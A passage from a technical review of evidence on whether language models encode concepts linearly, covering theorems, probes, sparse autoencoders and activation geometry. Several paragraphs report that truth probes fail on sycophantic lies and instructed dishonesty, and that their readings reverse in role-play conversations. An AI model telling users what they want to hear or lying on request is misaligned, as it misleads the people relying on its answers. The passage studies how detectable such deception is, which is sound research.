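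Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, except the useless rule that sends everything to zero. An inner product, which fixes lengths and angles, makes a conversion possible. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes separable concepts orthogonal. This means that, for some symmetric, positive definite matrix M, γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 whenever concepts W and Z are separable. The vector Mγ_W then has a positive dot product with γ_W and a zero dot product with γ_Z for every Z separable from W. If there are enough separable concepts to fill the space, only the direction λ_W meets these conditions, so multiplying by M turns the word direction γ_W into the text direction λ_W.

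To estimate M, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept gives no information about the value of a separable concept. This leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. They have no principle for choosing these parameters, and settle on M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. This amounts to whitening the word vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions.

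The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes nearly everything look orthogonal. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, since the cosine between two of them in d dimensions has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Whitening pushes word vectors further apart, and could make all of them exactly orthogonal if the space had as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words.

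The post tests this on a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park et al. extended the theory to categories such as "mammal" within "animal". When the critics ran the same code on nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly"), the same right angles appeared. Right angles also appeared with random, untrained word vectors. They even appeared between words for joy and the direction for sadness, where one would expect the vectors to point in opposite directions.

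The theorems are conditional, so this does not refute them, but it leaves near-orthogonality with little value as evidence that a model has organised its concepts. Parallel differences are stronger evidence. If random directions are nearly perpendicular, the step from "king" to "queen" is very unlikely to line up with the step from "man" to "woman" by chance. But Park and colleagues assume parallelism, so their theory cannot explain it. The theory also covers only concepts that pairs of single words can express, and it is unclear what those pairs would be for truthfulness or sycophancy.

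### Next-word training and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derive parallelism itself in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified picture of language, a list of yes/no concepts determines the next word, and each combination of values has its own word. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open.

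Their first theorem assumes that the model's odds of male to female are the same in every text that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. For all such texts,

λ(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = λ(x)ᵀ(γ("woman") − γ("man")).

The two differences have the same dot product with each of these text vectors, so they are identical within the space that the text vectors span and can differ only in directions orthogonal to it. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent. Jiang and colleagues consider it stringent. In real text, for example, the odds of a female word depend heavily on which occupation the sentence mentions.

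Their second theorem drops the assumption and looks at texts that do settle gender. Let w₁ be the vector of a text that calls for a female word and w₀ the vector of one that calls for a male word. For each word pair with difference v, training has to reduce

exp(−vᵀw₁) + exp(vᵀw₀).

This loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so v keeps growing. Earlier work on classification showed that gradient descent then turns v towards the direction that separates w₁ from w₀ by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two text vectors, which are the same for every word pair, so all the differences end up parallel. If the text vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, then w₁ − w₀ also lines up with these differences.

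This result does not assume linearity, so it does explain it, but only for a small part of the problem. The loss includes only texts that determine the one concept, and the result holds in the limit of infinite training. The proof takes the text vectors from a lookup table, so it does not cover how a Transformer computes them. In simulations of the fuller problem, with three to seven concepts and the same number of dimensions, the average cosines between differences ranged from 0.97 to 1. In LLaMA-2, an open-weight language model, differences between text vectors aligned better with matching differences between word vectors than with others, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

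The theorems, including Park and colleagues', show that the step between the two values of a yes/no concept is parallel across contexts. Those two values always lie on a line, because any two points do. A concept with many values, such as a date, could still follow the parabola from the start of this argument.

### Models with the same output probabilities

The theorem that comes closest to a single global map needs no concepts at all. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models that assign the same probability to every next word after every text. Suppose both have d-dimensional final vectors, λ(x) in one and λ′(x) in the other. For any two words a and b, the log-odds must agree:

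(γ′(a) − γ′(b))ᵀλ′(x) = (γ(a) − γ(b))ᵀλ(x).

Choose d pairs of words and put their differences into the columns of two matrices, L′ for the primed model and L for the other. The d equations become L′ᵀλ′(x) = Lᵀλ(x), and if L′ is invertible,

λ′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀλ(x).

The matrix on the right does not depend on the text, so one linear map takes every final vector of one model to the corresponding vector of the other. For the map to be invertible, L must also be invertible. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. It means there must be enough different words for the differences between their vectors to span the space. The condition holds with d + 1 words in general position, and real vocabularies are far larger. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have output layers of the required form.

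This proof does not require concepts to lie along directions. If one model arranged the months in a circle, the other would have to arrange them in a circle or an ellipse, and the map would still be exact. So a good affine fit between two final layers would not show that either model encodes its concepts linearly.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the diversity condition and allows the models to have different dimensions. Suppose the text vectors have a third coordinate, but all word vectors have the same value there. That coordinate adds the same amount to every word's dot product, so it cancels in the softmax. It could hold any function of the text, however nonlinear, and could differ completely between two models with identical outputs. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map (with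 a matching one for the word vectors) relates the parts of their vectors that affect those probabilities.

They then ask which linear properties such models must share. One of them concerns questions. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and q the question "What is the written language?" A model represents q linearly if an affine map takes the vector for the text alone to the vector for the text followed by the question:

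λ(s + q) = A_qλ(s) + a_q.

If a second model's vectors are λ′ = Mλ, with M invertible, then

λ′(s + q) = MA_qM⁻¹λ′(s) + Ma_q,

which is again affine. Either all models with the same probabilities have this property or none do. (Without the diversity condition, the property must also involve only the parts of the vectors that count.) The theorem does not settle which of the two is the case.

In the part of the space that affects the model's predictions, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds within one pair are the same multiple of the log-odds within the other after every possible text. Marconato and colleagues point out that strings of random characters could also meet this condition. Linear structure in the final layer is therefore a symmetry of the model's predictions, and its explanation probably has to come from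 regularities in how people write.

Real models never match exactly. They may lack the capacity to reproduce the distribution of the training text, and the softmax gives some probability even to sequences that never occur. They also often have different vocabularies. Even models with similar probabilities may have very different log-odds. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the difference barely affects the training loss, but the log-odds differ by almost seven. Errors in the log-odds carry over to the predicted vectors through (L′ᵀ)⁻¹, which can enlarge the errors. The theorem is a good reason to try a linear map between final layers, but only affine fits between real models can show how well such a map works.

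### Linear interfaces inside the network

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) base their argument on the Transformer's architecture instead of its training. The parts of a Transformer pass information to each other through matrices, such as the one an attention head uses to copy information from token to token, or the one that holds the word vectors. They prove that if a feature occurs in more than one context, and some fixed weighted sum of such a matrix's outputs can recover it, then the feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

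The proof uses the fact that a weighted sum of a matrix's outputs is a dot product wᵀh with the activation h. Changing h in a direction perpendicular to w does not change the result, so only the component of h along w affects this readout. The vector w does not depend on the context.

However, the definition already includes the linear readout. The parabola (s, s²) satisfies it with w = (1, 0) and has the first axis as its invariant subspace, so the theorem holds for that encoding even though it is curved. Also, not every component that reads a feature inside a Transformer has to recover it linearly, since MLPs are nonlinear. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) is more explicit about the order of the argument. It takes linear directions for attributes as given and derives a hierarchy of concepts from them.

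Saurez and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer Transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. Small Transformers often solve such tasks by arranging the numbers in circles. With the MLP, one network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems without forming any circles, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The probe succeeded in the runs where circles appeared.

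Linearly readable answers therefore depend partly on the linear output layer, not on training alone. This is compatible with the explanation from gradient descent, because Jiang and colleagues' proofs rely on dot products with word vectors, which an MLP output removes. Saurez and colleagues, however, present the two explanations as opposed.

### How concept directions align during training

Jiang and colleagues predict perfect alignment at the end of training, and real networks seldom reach it. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve a case in which one can follow the alignment exactly. Their data have two concepts, shape (s = ±1) and colour (c = ±1), and their network has two layers and no nonlinear functions. Apart from a constant, the average activation for each combination is

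sa + cb + sce,

where a, b and e are perpendicular vectors. The last term is an interaction, present when a red square differs from what "red" and "square" would give separately. The step from circle to square is 2(a + e) among red objects and 2(a − e) among blue ones. With ν = ‖e‖²/‖a‖², the cosine between the two steps is

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

Yang and colleagues call α the degree of abstraction. It equals 1 when the shape direction is the same for both colours. To work out how α changes during training, they assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current activations and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept. Under these assumptions, the squared length of each component late in training grows in proportion to the square root of the product of its strength in the inputs, its strength in the targets, and time. Time cancels in the ratio, so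 ν ends up at √(ν_in ν_target).

If the inputs have ν = 1, meaning no abstraction, and the targets have ν = 1/9, the network finishes with ν = 1/3 and α = 0.5. Alignment is perfect only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. Separate labels for shape and colour contain none, which is why simpler theories of classification predict α = 1. The next word in a text often depends on combinations of concepts, so there is less reason to expect perfect alignment in a language model.

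This is the clearest evidence among the theorems that linearity is a matter of degree. Even a fully linear network need not represent a concept as one direction. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks with either of two common nonlinear functions, applying the function lowers the cosine. They find the same pattern in Gemma 4, a language model, where removing nonlinear functions made linear probes generalise better. But the exact solutions cover only two concepts and squared error, a very different setting from a Transformer predicting text.

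### Separate subspaces and limited room

A different argument starts from economy. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), several hidden processes jointly produce each token, and a model has to keep track of the likely state of each. Take two hidden coins, with probabilities p and q of showing heads. A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four outcomes:

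(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

A factored representation stores only p and q, in perpendicular directions. Shai and colleagues prove that if the processes update separately once the token is known, the joint probabilities remain products like these, so the factored representation loses no information.

The example also shows that two models could hold exactly the same information even though a single affine map can convert between their representations in only one direction. Adding the first two joint probabilities gives p, and adding the first and third gives q, so a linear map takes the joint representation to the factored one. The reverse map must compute the product pq, which no affine map can do.

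A network may not learn a factored representation even when one is possible, so Shai and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained small Transformers on tokens from five processes with three-dimensional states. The joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to about 10, while the predicted number for the joint representation was 135. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned the factored representation first and added dimensions later. This is good evidence that small Transformers tend to learn factored representations rather than joint ones when the data is built from separate parts.

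Garg and colleagues study whether a model has room for enough concepts by asking how many dimensions it needs to store m features linearly when at most k are active in any text. If later layers may decode the features nonlinearly, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If a linear probe has to recover every feature to within a fixed error ε, about k² log m are enough, and the minimum cannot be much lower. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and quadruples the number needed for linear probes.

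The upper bound comes from giving the features random directions and using the same directions as probes. Each active feature shifts another feature's reading by the dot product of their directions. If all these products are below ε/k, then k active features shift a reading by less than ε in total. The largest product among m random directions is around √(log m / d), so keeping it below ε/k requires d ≈ k² log m/ε².

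For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the table of every probe's response to every feature, which has rank at most d and values near 1 on its diagonal. By a known result, such a table must also have sizeable entries off the diagonal. Applying this to every large group of features shows that some probe responds substantially to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so a text containing those k features pushes the probe's error past ε. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the probe hardly helps when the features are yes/no.

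So a linear code can hold exponentially many features, as long as few are active at once. This shows that such a code is possible at any layer, but not that training finds one. It also gives limited support to a global affine map, because a probe can detect a rare feature reliably and still have a very low R². Suppose a feature has strength 1 in one text out of 10,000 and is absent from the rest. A probe with a typical error of 0.1 detects it reliably, but the feature's variance is about 0.0001 and the probe's mean squared error is 0.01, so its R² is about −99.

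A high R² can also be misleading. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives an example with two concepts in which the representation contains no information about one of them. A linear fit still has an R² of 0.991, because the other concept accounts for most of the variance. After whitening, the R² drops to 0.564.

### Final-layer theorems and middle-layer findings

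Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, like those of Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer. So do the identifiability results. Yet linear probes and steering tend to work best in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite Agarwal, Navani and Barez, who studied six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and found that both methods worked best at layer 15 of 28. Studies that found nonlinear representations most often found them in the last layer. If the output layer were the main source of linearity, we would expect roughly the opposite.

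The final-layer results alone do not extend to earlier layers. Two networks can be identical except that one changes its middle-layer activations from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ + h₁²) and reverses the change in the next layer. Their final vectors and probabilities are the same, but no affine map takes the middle-layer activations of one to those of the other. The layers after a middle layer act as a nonlinear readout, much like the MLP in the modular division experiment. A researcher who uses a single affine map for a middle layer therefore needs evidence from that layer.

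Why the middle layers look so linear remains an open problem. Attention reads every layer through matrices, which may favour features that a matrix can extract. Another suggestion is that networks tend to store information in a form that takes little computation to retrieve, though Lee and colleagues consider this largely speculative.

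## Evidence from reading concepts out of activations

Researchers can test whether a layer encodes a concept by trying to predict the concept from the layer's activations. Much of the evidence for linear encoding comes from such tests. Researchers use linear probes to find concepts they have chosen in advance, and sparse autoencoders to find directions that nobody has labelled yet.

### How a linear probe works

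To build a probe for latitude, a researcher runs thousands of place names through a model and saves the activation of each name's last token at one layer. These activations form the rows of a matrix A, and the true latitudes form a column Y. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, use ridge regression, which picks the weights w that minimise

‖Y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second discourages large weights, so that the probe relies less on accidental patterns in the sample. The solution is w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, and the predicted latitude for a new activation h is wᵀh. Fitting the probe does not change the model. The score is the R² on places held out of training.

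For a yes/no concept such as truth, a logistic regression probe turns wᵀh + b into a probability. Its score is either accuracy or AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false example above every true one.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a simpler method in *The Geometry of Truth*. They subtract the average activation of false statements from that of true ones to get a direction θ. In the earlier example, where a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), this method gives (1, 0) if cat texts are no happier than others. But a reading along (1, 0) also includes "happy". To correct for this, they use the weights Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance of activations within the two groups. If "happy" causes most of the variation within the groups in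 the example, the correction turns (1, 0) towards (1, −1), the weights that measure "cat" without "happy".

### A board game and two sets of labels

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. From lists of moves alone, the model learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified 20% to 23% of tiles, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a nonlinear hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The model therefore appeared to represent the board nonlinearly.

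Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, because the same network predicts moves for both players in turn. In their paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, linear probes for black and white reached 62% accuracy at the earliest layer and about 75% after that. Probes for "mine" and "yours" started at 91% and reached 99% by the middle of the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures.

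The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when ct = 1. If the model stores ct and t along separate directions, a probe for colour has to multiply them, since c = (ct)t, and no affine function can do that. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile but did no better than chance on the colour of the rest would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76%. This is close to what the linear probes for black and white achieved.

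A failed linear probe is weak evidence against linear encoding, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept. A probe that succeeds with one set of labels may fail with another, which limits affine maps between networks. Suppose one network stored only which pieces were "mine" and whose turn it was, and a second stored the board as black and white. Linear probes would succeed on both networks, each with its own labels, but no affine map could take the first network's activations to the second's.

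### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark moved from yes/no concepts to continuous ones and from a toy model to Llama-2. They collected names of places in the world, the United States and New York City, along with historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. The probes had to predict coordinates for the places and dates for the rest. As a test of linearity, they compared the linear probes with nonlinear ones that had 256 hidden units. The largest model gave these R² values on held-out data:

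| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes barely outperformed the linear ones, so a linear function recovers nearly all the information about location and date that the more flexible probes could find in these activations. A linear probe can also read a value stored along a parabola, so this result doesn't mean that the places lie on a flat map inside the model. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to the release dates in Llama-2-7b and looked for functions of the date, rather than the date itself, that a linear map could predict. It found several and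 used them to trace how the representation changes with the date.

### Hundreds of concepts

Later work has made the search for concepts much faster. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, begin with a nonlinear predictor f of a concept at each layer. They average the matrix ∇f(h)∇f(h)ᵀ over the training activations h, where ∇f(h) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The leading eigenvector of this average is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall. A final predictor combines the activations' projections onto such directions from all layers.

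This method reached 93.8% accuracy on one test of whether an answer contained a hallucination, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Versions that used only linear or logistic regression reached 92.9% and 93.5%, so the nonlinear predictors helped a little. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the text, reached 65.2%. On another hallucination test, even the best version reached only 68.4%, so the nonlinear predictors did not make hallucination easy to detect from activations there.

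The same group extended the work in *Science* in February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts, including a fear of buttons, a boastful mood and the persona of Ada Lovelace, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. For "conspiracy theorist", they used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 on other subjects. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took under a minute on one GPU, and the method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. The researchers could not test closed models.

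This strongly supports the weak form of the hypothesis. However, 512 is the number of concepts the researchers identified and steered, and it does not measure how accurately they can be read. The researchers also chose the concepts themselves, so Smith's warning against inferring the strong form from the weak one applies here. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) cites the *Science* paper as grounds for assuming that a pretrained model already has a low-dimensional subspace for each task. Directions for several hundred selected concepts do not establish that assumption, though it is a reasonable starting point for a theory.

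### Whether a truth probe keeps working

A global map must work with one fixed set of weights, even on texts unlike those in its training data. Researchers have studied this kind of generalization most closely for the concept of truth.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The early results were encouraging: in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy. To check that the probes were not just detecting plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained others on likely and unlikely nonfactual text. Those probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which the true statements tended to be improbable.

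In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities reversed when "not" was added to the statements. The directions for the original and negated statements were roughly perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned. One possible explanation is that the early layers encode whether terms are closely associated. "Paris" is associated with "France" whether the sentence says that the city is in France or that it is not, so association indicates truth in the first case and falsehood in the second. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same reversal. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated facts was about 0 from layers 4 to 10, so a high score on simple facts did not show that a probe would work on negated ones.

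Results conflict on whether truth probes transfer across a wider range of tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they generally failed on new tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) may reconcile these findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and each transferred well to the other four. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and when the prompt asked the model to be dishonest. A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a linear function that worked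 across the domains did exist, but the narrower datasets were not enough to find it.

They could predict transfer almost perfectly from the similarity of two probes, provided they measured it as

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings. It predicted the AUROC on the new domain with an R² of 0.98, while the ordinary cosine between the weights managed 0.56. The ordinary cosine is misleading because the activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Weights in the other dimensions hardly affect the readings, but they do change the angle. Low cosines between probes are therefore poor evidence that a model has separate notions of truth.

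There is also more than one truth direction. Ying and colleagues found one direction, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked across the domains. After removing the general directions, they could still find others that worked in only one domain.

Context can also change a probe's reading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probes generalised poorly from short texts to long ones, and that broad generalisation required both new probe designs and varied training data. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. When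 they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few example exchanges, the probe's readings reversed.

The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by the facts, to the probe's training data and repeated the test with other conversations. During one in which the model discusses its own consciousness, the readings reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed about the same for basic science questions. They measured the difference between the readings for the factual and the non-factual answer. The probe's constant b cancels from that difference, so adjusting b could not have repaired the probe.

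One explanation is that the direction encodes what is true for the character the model is playing. The encoding could then still be perfectly linear, but it would represent a different concept from the one on the probe's label. The probe would still be unreliable for detecting falsehoods, but its failure would not show that the space is curved.

### What the probe itself contributes

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading out an answer the model has already computed. Like a map between latent spaces, a probe with more dimensions than training examples can fit even random labels, so researchers test it on held-out examples.

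Lee and colleagues describe a further safeguard, the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real concept, its success comes more from its own capacity than from the model. The difference between the two scores is called the probe's selectivity. Untrained networks provide another baseline, which is useful because probes can score well even on them. Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 70% of tiles right on an untrained Othello network.

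These controls detect memorisation, but they can miss a subtler problem that Gurnee and Tegmark identified. A model might have a separate direction for each country but no representation of latitude. A probe could still predict latitude by multiplying each country's direction by that country's average latitude and adding the results. It would place a held-out French town at roughly the right latitude by combining the model's representation of the country with an average latitude the probe had learned from other French towns.

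To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark kept whole countries out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes usually put places in the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents geography and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into ours. They add that a hierarchy of regions that ignored national borders could produce the same result.

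A concept that can be read from a model's activations may play no part in its output. Marks and Tegmark compared a direction found by logistic regression with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The two classified statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the logistic regression direction, trained on statements about cities, moved the model's verdict on false statements only 13% of the way towards its verdict on true ones. Adding the difference of averages moved it 77% of the way. Ying and colleagues found that steering along their most general truth direction slightly worsened the model's answers, even though that direction separated true from false statements well in every domain.

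Some readable concepts do affect the output, since adding the "mine" and "yours" directions in the Othello model changed its moves as expected. But late in the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model seems to have other ways of finding moves besides using the board, and a probe for the board would not reveal them.

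### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the researcher asks about. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of directions from a large collection of unlabelled activations. In the standard design, it first computes feature values from an activation h,

f = max(0, Uh + c),

and then rebuilds the activation from them as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ….

Each d is a direction of fixed length, and there are usually many more directions than dimensions. Training adjusts U, c, b and the directions to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The second term penalises active features, so most feature values are zero for any given text. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

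As Lee and colleagues recount, Huben and colleagues found interpretable features in the small model Pythia-70M this way, including one for words beginning with "w". Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. These features usefully add to the evidence from probes because nobody had to specify the concepts in advance.

However, the method assumes much of what people take it to confirm. It can only describe an activation as a sum of directions, so output in this form is not evidence that the model encodes concepts that way. Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence by itself, because a dictionary with one direction for every training text could reconstruct each text's activation from a single active feature, whatever shape the activations formed together. A dictionary could also cover a curve with many directions, each active along a short stretch.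 Lampinen and colleagues point out that the method also assumes a feature keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, and their results call this assumption into question.

The better evidence comes from properties that training does not build in. The formula does not require a feature to respond to one recognisable thing, or to change the model's behaviour in a matching way when a researcher strengthens it. When a feature does both, we have good reason to think that its direction is meaningful. This is evidence only about individual features, and a dictionary can contain many that nobody has managed to interpret.

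The dictionary also leaves part of each activation unexplained. In the standard design the penalty makes this unavoidable, because shrinking the active features slightly from a perfect reconstruction lowers the penalty in proportion to the change but raises the squared error only in proportion to the change's square. The remainder h − ĥ may also contain linear features that the dictionary is too small to include, such as Olah's missing coffee shops, or structure that no short sum of directions can capture. We cannot tell which from the remainder's size.

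Even a perfect dictionary would give an affine map only from feature values to activations. Recovering the values from the activations requires the nonlinear function max(0, ·), because the feature directions overlap.

### One reading and the rest of the activation

For many concepts in many models, a linear probe accurately recovers the concept from activations on new examples, and sometimes a more flexible probe does no better. But each probe outputs only one number, so even perfect probes for all 512 concepts in the *Science* study would leave at least 7,680 of an activation's 8,192 dimensions unconstrained.

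A successful readout is only limited evidence that an affine map between two layers fits well. Suppose an affine function of the earlier layer perfectly predicts one direction in the later layer, and that direction accounts for 2% of the later layer's variance. The R² of the best affine map between the layers is the average of its R² values along perpendicular directions, weighted by the variance along each. It could therefore be anywhere from 0.02 to 1, depending on how well the map predicts the other 98% of the variance.

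The choice of texts adds to the uncertainty. Activations on the truth datasets of Ying and colleagues varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so an affine map could fit all that variation and still fail on computer code or long conversations. Testing whether the map works more generally would require predicting whole activations on texts varied enough to cover the rest of the space.

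## Evidence from measuring the shape of activations

A probe gives one number per activation, which can be accurate whether the activations lie on a flat sheet or along a curve. To tell the two apart, researchers treat the activations as a cloud of points and measure its shape. The number of dimensions the cloud occupies and how much it bends within them both matter for a global affine map.

### Tools for measuring shape

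Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. If six components account for 95% of the variance, the activations lie close to a six-dimensional affine subspace. PCA does not reveal their shape within that subspace, since a circle and a filled disc, for example, both need two components. A few very long vectors can distort the result. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* found that the first token of a text has an unusually long activation in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, and often leaves that token out for this reason.

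Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the cloud of activations. It is one for a circle and two for a disc. The usual estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points lie evenly on an m-dimensional surface, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere on that surface within distance r₂. Since the volume of a ball grows with the mth power of its radius, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is μ⁻ᵐ. Half the activations on a curve (m = 1) should therefore have a ratio above 2, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

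*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fits m to the observed ratios after discarding the largest 10%. The estimated m rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle-to-deep layers and declines gradually towards the output. If the rise is real, no affine map can exactly predict a token's later activation from its earlier one, because no smooth function can raise the dimension of a set. The extra variation would have to come from other tokens, through attention.

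But the rise may be partly an artefact. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts over the early layers, which pushes their ratios towards one. TwoNN gives a high estimate when these ratios are close to one, so the estimate could rise merely because the activations spread out to similar distances from each other.

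A low intrinsic dimension does not prove that activations lie on a curved surface. If a model has 1,000 concept directions and uses two at a time, its activations lie on flat two-dimensional pieces that together span a much larger space. PCA then gives a high dimension estimate and TwoNN a low one, as they would for a single, heavily curved sheet.

A researcher can estimate the tangent space at an activation by applying PCA to only its nearest neighbours. The neighbours have to be close enough for the surface between them to be nearly flat, which in high dimensions requires an enormous collection of texts. *How to track your tangent space* mostly uses the pushforward instead, which takes the directions in which the input vectors of similar tokens differ and multiplies them by the Jacobian of the computation from the input to the layer in question. The pushforward needs no collection of activations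 from that layer, but it describes how the activation would respond to small changes in the input, including changes that no real text would produce.

Both methods assume a smooth surface, which can only approximate a layer's set of activations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this set as all the activations the model can produce at that layer from any sequence of tokens. Because the vocabulary is finite, the set consists of separate points.

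Researchers can also compare two layers by checking whether each activation keeps the same neighbours. The neighbourhood overlap in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) is

χ = (1/N) Σᵢ (shared neighbours of i)/k,

where N is the number of activations and each has k nearest neighbours in each layer. As noted earlier, an affine map need not preserve nearest neighbours. For example, (1, 0) is nearer to the origin than (0, 2) is, but tripling the first coordinate reverses the order. A gently bent sheet, on the other hand, can keep all its neighbours even though no affine map would bend it. So a low overlap does not rule out an affine map, and a high one does not establish it.

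### Circles and helices

The best-known curved features are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that cannot be reduced to separate one-dimensional ones. It found circles for the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, like working out which day comes four days after Saturday.

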